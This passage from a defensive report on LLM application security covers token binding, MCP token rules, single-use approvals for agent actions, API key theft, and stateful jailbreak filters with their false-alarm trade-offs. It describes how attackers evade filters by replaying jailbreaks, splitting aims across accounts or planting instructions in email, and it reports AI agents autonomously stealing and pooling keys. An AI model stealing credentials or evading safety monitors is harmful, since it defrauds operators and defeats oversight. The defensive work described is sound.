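The last row is a particular problem for LLM applications. DPoP doesn't cover the body of a request, because Fett and colleagues wanted to keep the standard simple. Chat requests typically all go to the same address by the same method, and the body contains the whole conversation. If the provider keeps no record of identifiers, a thief could use a copied proof to send any prompt until the proof expires. Keeping a record limits each proof to one use, so the thief gains nothing unless their request arrives before the shop's. The standard allows extra information in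 the proof, so a provider could also require it to include a hash of the body.

The record is small. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second and accepts proofs for 60 seconds has to remember 60,000 identifiers, which take up less than a megabyte at 12 bytes each. Sharing the record among servers is harder than storing it. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that strict single use may not be feasible when several servers behind one address have no common storage.

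A thief who also has the private key can sign a valid proof for any request, so DPoP gives no more protection than an ordinary token. The key is much harder to steal if it is kept in hardware that signs with it but never releases it. Even then, an attacker who can run code on the shop's server can make the hardware sign whatever they want while they have access. They can also prepare proofs dated in the future and take them away to use later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a work computer and later uses them on another machine to avoid the bank's audits. The provider can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the provider chose.

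DPoP would have helped against Storm-2139 if the group had found only tokens, for instance in public code or a log file. It would not have helped a customer who published the private key in the same file. An operator can use DPoP with a provider only if the provider supports it, but can also use it between its own programs.

### What MCP requires of sessions and tokens

Agents add more places where a copied credential could work, because each tool may have its own server. Under MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, a tool server can give each connection a session identifier, which the agent's software sends with later requests. If the server treated that identifier as a login, anyone who copied it from a log could continue the session as the agent.

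The security guidance for the November 2025 version of the MCP specification forbids this. A server must not use sessions for authentication, and if it requires authorisation, it must verify every request. The guidance also calls for unguessable session identifiers and recommends tying each one to a user. Every request must include the access token, even within a session. In December 2025, MCP's maintainers announced plans to make the protocol stateless, so later versions may handle sessions differently.

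The same version also limits where a token works. A tool server must reject tokens that were not issued for it, and must not forward an agent's token to another service. A token stolen from the calendar tool should therefore not work at the payment tool. Fett and colleagues describe this kind of restriction as too cumbersome for many deployments, so operators should test that their servers enforce it.

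MCP's standard tokens are still bearer tokens. Anyone who steals the payment tool's token can use it there until it expires, unless the operator adds a protection like DPoP.

### Approving one action once

A person's approval can also become a bearer secret. Suppose a support manager lets an agent refund $60 on order 2941, but the software records only "refunds approved". The agent can then reuse that record for any order and any amount. An attacker who plants instructions in a customer's email could exploit this without stealing anything, because the agent already holds the approval.

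The record should therefore identify the manager, the action, every parameter that matters, an expiry time and a unique number:

| Field | Value in the example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund | The agent uses the approval to cancel the order |
| Parameters | Order 2941, $60, the customer's original card | The agent pays $600, or pays another card |
| Expiry | Today at 17:00 | The agent pays next week, after the customer has withdrawn the complaint |
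| Unique number, accepted once | 8806 | The agent pays twice |

Leaving out the parameters creates the same gap as DPoP's uncovered request body, because the software checks which tool the agent calls but not what the agent tells that tool to do. The safest design is for the payment program to take the amount and the card from the approval record and ignore any values the agent sends. The approval screen should also show the manager those stored values, because a summary written by the model could differ from what the program will do.

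The manager's approval has to be single-use, not just each permission based on it. Otherwise, the agent could make a duplicate payment like the $500 transfer that Xu and colleagues described. If the payment program marks approval 8806 as used in the same database operation that records the refund, a second permission based on that approval will fail. One-use tickets for tool results work similarly, but they show only that the agent has current evidence, while an approval shows that a person agreed to the action.

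The drawback is more interruptions. A manager who has to approve eighty small refunds a day will soon approve them without reading them, which defeats the purpose of asking. For routine actions, the manager could instead approve a limited budget, such as ten refunds of up to $20 each before 17:00. The agent could still misuse that approval, but the shop could lose at most $200.

### Theft of model access in 2025 and 2026

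Attackers continued to steal API keys after the Microsoft lawsuit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fifteen JetBrains Marketplace Plugins Found Stealing API Keys* reports that the security firm Aikido found at least 15 malicious add-ons for programmers' editing software, released between October 2025 and June 2026. The add-ons worked as advertised, but they also sent the attacker any model provider API key that a user entered. Users had installed them about 70,000 times, but the number of stolen keys is unknown. Customers who paid for the add-ons received a key from the attacker's server, so Aikido suspects, but has not proved, that the attacker was reselling keys stolen from other users.

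AI agents have also begun to steal keys. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon uncovered a campaign in which agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications, took their keys, tested them and put the working ones in a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to make the model requests they needed to find more keys. The campaign ran from 3 October to 5 November 2026, when Amazon's decoy servers captured requests containing the agents' own records. The records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the agents did not necessarily break into all of them.

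### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

An operator that still depends on API keys can limit the damage from theft with ordinary controls such as spending limits and short-lived tokens. Suppose a thief can run up $200 an hour in charges with a stolen key. If the thief starts at 18:00 on Friday and the operator notices at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours of use comes to $12,600. A limit of $100 a day would reduce that to $400, because the period includes parts of four calendar days. A token that expires after an hour, and that the thief can't renew, would reduce it to $200.

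A **spending limit** has to block further requests once it is reached, so the operator should check that its provider's limit does more than send an email. However, a limit that blocks requests also lets a thief shut the application down by using up the day's allowance. Giving each application its own key and limit confines the outage to one application, and a warning at half the limit gives the operator time to react. Limits protect each key's owner more than they hinder the thief, who can spread requests over a pool of keys like the one Amazon found.

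Short-lived credentials help only if the thief can't get new ones. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes a 2026 attack on an Azure customer in which Microsoft counted five tokens issued to one hijacked program identity. Someone who holds the long-lived secret behind such an identity can keep requesting new tokens. The main burst of deletions also lasted only about seven minutes, well within the life of a one-hour token. Narrow permissions would have helped more, since the attacker relied on the broad roles that the customer had given the identity. Deletion locks blocked some of the operations.

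**Alerts on new locations** suit keys that only a server uses, because its requests normally come from a few known addresses. The agents in Amazon's report tested each key before pooling it, so an alert on the first request from an unfamiliar address could warn the owner before the heavy spending begins. Alerting only on requests from a different country is much less reliable. The complaint against Storm-2139 describes a rented Amazon computer in Virginia at one end of the group's route into Azure, so a US customer watching for foreign traffic might have seen nothing unusual. Where the provider allows it, the operator can also restrict the key to a list of approved addresses.

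**Fast revocation** is necessary because fixing the flaw that exposed a key does not cancel the key. On 18 November 2026, Microsoft discovered a flaw in Azure API Management, a gateway that often stores credentials for the services behind it, and fixed the flaw the next day. Help Net Security's *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers’ secrets* (2026) explains that credentials the attackers had already taken could still work, so customers had to replace them. Norway's National Security Authority advised every user of the gateway to assume that the attackers had its secrets and to change them all.

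An operator can do this quickly only if it knows which programs use each key. It should practise the replacement in advance by issuing a new key, moving the programs over and cancelling the old one. During a theft, it may have to cancel the old key first, even if the application stops for a few minutes. Cancelling an access token can take longer to have an effect, because some services check the token's signature themselves without checking with the authorisation server that the token is still valid. These services accept a cancelled token until it expires, which is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

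## Filters that remember earlier requests

A filter that keeps a record of what people ask could detect repetition that a stateless filter can't, such as one person sending the same jailbreak forty times or several accounts sending the same transcript. Similarly, an alert on a stolen key works only if the operator has a record of where the key's earlier requests came from.

### What the filter has to keep

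Suppose the online shop's filter gives every message a suspicion score and blocks any that score 0.7 or more. A customer sends three messages.

| Message | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Change the email address on my account | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Send order 2941 to a new address | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Tell the courier to leave it without a signature | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Each message passes the filter on its own, but together they look like they come from someone who has taken over another person's account and wants to redirect a parcel. A filter that adds up the scores would stop the third message, but it would also stop an honest customer who has just moved house and will be at work when the parcel arrives.

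If the three messages are in one conversation and the operator can trust the chat history, a stateless filter that reads the whole history can also add up their scores. The filter needs memory when the messages arrive in separate conversations or when repetition is the only warning sign. The patterns it can detect then depend on which users' requests it stores together.

| Scope | What the filter keeps | What it can notice | How an attacker avoids it |
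|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | A running score or summary | Slow escalation | Starts a new conversation |
| One account | Fingerprints or embeddings of recent requests, and a count of refusals | One prompt, or one rewound history, sent many times | Opens another account |
| All accounts | The same for everybody | One transcript arriving from several accounts | Rewords it for each account |

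The most direct defense against resending is to keep a record of each account's requests. A prompt that works on 2% of independent sends has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100. If the operator suspends an account after five refused requests that closely resemble each other, the chance per account falls to about 10%, and the attacker needs 20 accounts to make the same 100 attempts. Unlike a library of known attacks, this check can catch a prompt that no one has captured before.

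A filter that tracks only one conversation or one account can miss attackers who spread a harmful aim over separate sessions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that this tactic often defeated even a monitor that compared many independent conversations.

### Near-copies of images in 2019

Remembering requests to catch attackers predates today's chatbots. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) applied the idea to services that label images. An attacker can sometimes get such a service to mislabel a picture by changing it slightly. If the service returns only a label, the attacker has to test thousands of near-identical versions to find a change that works, and a filter that remembers earlier requests can detect the attack from their similarity.

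The defence stores each account's recent images for a limited period. It doesn't keep the pictures themselves. A small neural network *E*, the encoder, turns each one into an embedding of 256 numbers. For every new image *q*, the filter finds the 50 most similar stored images, $n_1$ to $n_{50}$, and computes the average distance to them:

$$D(q) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \lVert E(q) - E(n_i) \rVert$$

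A small *D* means that the account has recently sent many near-copies. Chen and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it if someone sent the whole training collection in random order. After an alarm, the service cancels the account and the attacker has to open another.

Two standard attacks took about 14,700 and 325,000 queries to succeed, and set off 288 and 6,377 alarms. That is one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible, because the filter needs 50 stored images before it can check the next one. The best attack that Chen and colleagues designed against their own defence disguised the images and succeeded 76% of the time, but it still set off 97 alarms on average, so an attacker would need about 97 accounts. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) later demonstrated a better-adapted attack, in which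 the attacker first learns how a filter measures similarity and then avoids close matches.

### What carries over to text

A chatbot operator can copy the general design by storing compact codes instead of full requests, comparing each new request with the account's recent ones, and measuring success by the number of accounts an attacker has to use up.

A threshold of 50 near-copies is too high here, because a CHASE recording needed only 2.4 sends per success on GPT-4o. A filter that reacts to the third copy would catch more attackers, but it could also flag honest users, whose text often repeats. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that even with images, harmless sequences such as stills from a security camera can trigger a similarity check.

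Similarity is also a less reliable guide to meaning in text than in images. Two nearly identical pictures usually show the same thing, but adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse its meaning.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge another gap, which matters more for replay. If an attacker develops a doctored image on their own model and sends the service only the finished version, the defence can't detect it because the service never receives the failed attempts. An attacker can likewise record a jailbreak on a weak model and replay it against a stronger one. A record of one account's requests won't help until the attacker starts resending the jailbreak, but a record covering all accounts may help if several people use the same recording.

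### DeepContext: a summary that changes with every turn

The image defence looks for repetition. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, February 2026), a paper from the AI security company Highflame, describes a defence that instead looks for slow escalation within one conversation.

For each user message, a small language model produces an embedding $e_t$ that gives extra weight to words associated with attacks. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, combines the embedding with a summary of the earlier turns, $h_{t-1}$, to get a new summary:

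$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed summary that takes the new message into account, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Each entry of $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old value to replace, so an entry of 0.1 keeps 90% of it. A classifier then reads the summary and the embedding of the latest message, so one blatant request can still trigger an alarm in a previously harmless conversation.

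The network has three layers with 2,048 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the filter must store about 12 kilobytes for each open conversation, however long the conversation gets.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. They tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. They don't state a false-alarm rate, but it can be calculated from their other figures. DeepContext caught 83% of the jailbreaks, or about 174, and 86% of its alarms were correct. That makes about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. The table gives the same calculation for seven of the nine filters they compared it with.

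| Filter | Jailbreaks caught | Implied false alarms | Average turn of detection | Delay per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% | 4.2 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.0% | 5.8 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 3.1% | 5.0 | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano, prompted as a judge | 55% | 3.4% | 5.7 | 317 ms |
| Google Model Armor | 54% | 8.3% | 4.6 | 81 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 5.9% | 6.1 | 43 ms |
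| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 1.8% | 3.1 | 64 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 1.8% | 8.0 | 77 ms |

The comparison of DeepContext with Granite Guardian and GPT-5 nano is the most informative, because all three raise false alarms at about the same rate and DeepContext catches about 50% more jailbreaks than either of the others. Qwen3Guard's early detections are less impressive because it caught only about a third of the attacks, probably the most obvious ones.

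Albrethsen and colleagues gave Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-5 nano either the last five turns or the whole conversation. The main results match the five-turn version. None of the models did better with the whole conversation, and Llama Guard 4's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.51 to 0.42. So giving a guard model more text doesn't guarantee better detection of escalation, although a model trained for long conversations might do better.

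The test probably overstates DeepContext's performance, for two reasons. DeepContext's training data included other conversations from three of the collections used in the test, which gave it an advantage over filters that had never seen those collections. The harmless conversations were also shorter than the jailbreaks, with a median of four turns against seven. DeepContext raised its alarms at turn 4.2 on average, and about half of the harmless conversations had ended by then. The false alarm rate could be higher than 3.5% for honest users who chat for thirty turns.

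DeepContext has a clearer advantage in speed, though the paper is inconsistent about its size, giving Granite Guardian's delay as 125 milliseconds in the results and 1,430 milliseconds in the discussion. The delays for cloud services include network time. Without a graphics processor, DeepContext took 474 milliseconds per turn.

Albrethsen and colleagues report that some false alarms came from complicated requests involving tools, which would be a nuisance for agents. They didn't test the filter against attackers who knew about it. The average turn at which the filter raised an alarm doesn't show whether it did so before the model gave a harmful answer.

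A replayed transcript raises a problem that the paper doesn't cover. If a caller supplies twelve old turns in a new request, the filter has no summary of them and has to process each turn to build one. The paper describes an encoder that reads only user messages, so an invented or borrowed assistant message would not affect the summary. DeepContext would therefore work best on a service that keeps the chat history on its own server.

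### CoopGuard: one experiment in two papers

*CoopGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter against attackers who repeatedly reword a refused request. One component scores each message and adds up the scores, giving older ones less weight. Other components write vague or misleading replies to waste the attacker's time, log the attack, and choose the response.

Any running score requires a compromise over how quickly old messages lose weight. In the shop example, an honest customer whose messages each score 0.1 would reach the limit of 0.7 at the seventh message if old scores kept their full weight. If each score instead loses 20% of its weight with every later message, that customer's total never exceeds 0.5. But the three suspicious messages then add up to only 0.67, so the filter misses them.

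The test set contains 5,200 attack prompts, built from 100 harmful requests by rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. When CoopGuard protected the model, attackers who reworded their requests over several turns succeeded 1.1% of the time on GPT-5, 2.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.0% on DeepSeek-V3. With the best competing defence for each model, the rates were 3.0%, 2.8% and 6.8%, so the improvement was large only on GPT-5.

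A July paper by the same team, *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), uses the same test set and reports identical main results, including the error margins, so the two papers should count as one experiment. There is some doubt about which model the components ran on, because the April paper names GPT-4 and the July paper names GPT-5.

In the July paper's test on a mix of attacks and harmless messages, CoopGuard missed 2% of the attacks and flagged 9% of the harmless messages. It also added 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to each turn. Ordinary answers got somewhat worse, and GPT-5's average quality score fell from 8.43 to 7.82.

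### Comparing everybody's requests

A filter that covers all accounts has to decide which requests belong together. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this without account data. Its filter compares each request with earlier traffic and looks for requests that seem to serve the same harmful aim, even if they have few words in common. This loose grouping can make honest people who ask about related topics look like a coordinated attack, so a second encoder, which measures ordinary similarity of meaning, has to support the match before the filter counts suspicion of one request against another. TwinGate caught over 76% of the malicious aims in its test and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

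Two members of that team later identified limits to the approach. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of deciding what to block against attackers whose accounts the service could not connect. A filter misses the attack if it splits one attacker's requests into several groups, and it blocks honest people if it groups strangers together. Once the attackers could retry, none of the ten methods stopped them while staying within the study's limits on wrongful blocks, which were 1% for harmless requests resembling the attack and 0.5% for other traffic. The researchers conclude that a service needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for opening new ones.

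Their result is about attacks that spread one aim over many different requests. The same transcript sent from six accounts is much easier to catch, because the filter only has to match the text.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its filter catches 95% of the hostile requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. It produces about 950 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones, so the share that is correct is

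$$\frac{950}{950 + 10{,}000} \approx 8.7\%$$

The filter is accurate, but harmless requests outnumber hostile ones by 10,000 to 1. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests. At two minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes 365 hours.

DeepContext's 86% precision comes from a test with one attack for every four harmless conversations. If 1,000 of 10 million conversations were attacks and its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would raise about 830 correct alerts and 350,000 false ones, so about one alert in 420 would be correct.

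### Several alerts from one account

Counting alerts by account can help a great deal. Suppose 100 hostile accounts send ten requests each, and about 500,000 honest accounts send 20 each. If false alarms are independent, requiring more than one alert before flagging an account excludes nearly all the honest ones.

| Alerts needed in a day | Hostile accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
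|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 94 | 52% |
| 3 | 100 | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that false alarms on one account are independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses in the morning will probably ask about them again in the afternoon. Suppose all the false alarms came from 500 honest people whose work makes every request look suspicious. The filter would still raise 10,000 false alerts a day, but all 500 people would reach three alerts and be flagged. Only 17% of the flagged accounts would then be hostile.

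Real traffic is probably somewhere between these cases, and an operator can find out where by checking how often accounts with one false alarm have a second. If somebody sends the same message three times, a filter that scores only the text will give it the same score each time, which adds no evidence that the text is harmful. The operator should count the three messages as one alert about content and record the repeats separately as evidence of persistence.

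Missed attacks also cluster. A filter that misses one attacker's style at 9:00 will probably miss it again at 9:05, so ten requests from that attacker don't provide ten independent chances to detect them.

### What the memory costs

Storage is the smallest drawback of keeping earlier requests. Chen and colleagues estimated that a customer who sent images at the maximum rate Google then allowed would fill 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours, which would cost about 14 cents a month to store. They also warned that keeping users' queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. That risk is probably greater for chatbots than for the image services they studied, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and colleagues.

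Storing embeddings instead of full text reduces the exposure but doesn't make the record anonymous, because anyone who has the record and the encoder can test whether an account asked about, for example, bankruptcy. A keyed hash reveals much less if somebody steals the record without the secret key, but it matches only exact copies. A reasonable arrangement is to keep keyed hashes for a month, embeddings for a day or two, and full text only for requests that triggered an alert.

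Privacy law may limit which earlier requests an operator can store and for how long. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an operator needs a legal basis for storing personal data, must tell users what it does with the data, and must not keep it longer than the purpose requires. Preventing abuse can be a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't justify keeping every conversation indefinitely.

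Zero-retention contracts can rule out any monitoring by the model provider. A customer that has paid for its prompts not to be stored can reasonably object if the provider stores summaries of them. The contract should specify whether summaries, hashes and scores count as retained data. The operator may still be able to keep its own record, which is often more useful because the provider may see all of the operator's customers as a single account.

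**Attackers with many accounts** can divide their attempts among them. *Blacklight* (2020) reported that the 2019 defence flagged only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which left it open to a persistent attacker who switched accounts. The protection depends largely on how hard it is to get new accounts. Twenty accounts are a nuisance to obtain if each needs its own phone number, but twenty free sign-ups take a few minutes. Stolen keys, like the pool in Amazon's report, give attackers accounts with a history of legitimate use.

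Shared addresses cause the opposite mistake, blocking legitimate users. If 2,000 students reach the service through one university address and each sends five requests a day, a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alerts a day from that address, so a limit of three alerts per address would block the whole campus.

Honest researchers and testers send the same kinds of repeated requests as attackers. An operator who reruns a captured jailbreak 149 times to check that it no longer works would trip any filter that counts repeats. Test accounts can be exempt, but the exemption should apply only to a separate test system with no customer data, because anyone who stole a test key would be exempt too.

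### What to do with an alert

When only one alert in twelve is correct, the operator has to choose a response that is tolerable for the other eleven people.

| Response | Effect on an attacker | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Stops this attempt, but reveals that the wording failed | No answer, often with no explanation |
| Slow the account down | Makes resending impractical | A short wait, if the delay starts small |
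| Ask for identity | Raises the price of each new account | Some effort and the loss of anonymity |
| Send to human review | Can reveal a pattern that the filter missed | A stranger reads the conversation, and the answer may come hours later |

Delays work well against resending if they grow. Suppose the service makes an account wait one second after the first refused near-copy and doubles the wait after each further one. An honest user who triggers one false alarm waits only a second, but an attacker has to wait 17 minutes in total before the eleventh send and 12 days before the twenty-first. CoopGuard's fixed delay of up to 1.5 seconds per turn adds at most two and a half minutes to 100 sends.

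An identity check suits requests that lead to an action. In the shop example, the service could send a code to the customer's old email address before it redirects the parcel. A customer who has moved house would lose a minute, but a thief without access to that mailbox couldn't continue. Albrethsen and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, something similar for agents. As suspicion rises, the system would remove access to sensitive databases or require a person's approval without ending the conversation.

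Refusal makes sense when a single harmful answer could do serious damage, even if most of the refused requests are harmless. Banning an account after one alert is harder to justify, and it helps the attacker work out what triggered the filter. Chen and colleagues suggest banning the account only after some further queries. On a chatbot, those queries could produce harmful answers, so the service should refuse suspicious requests immediately and delay only the ban.

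Human reviewers can't read 10,950 alerts a day, but they could review the 194 accounts that had two alerts in the example with independent false alarms. They need the surrounding requests to judge an account fairly, so the operator must have kept those requests.

CoopGuard's misleading replies are the hardest response to defend, because a customer among the 9% flagged by mistake could act on a deliberately useless answer. A customer who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere.
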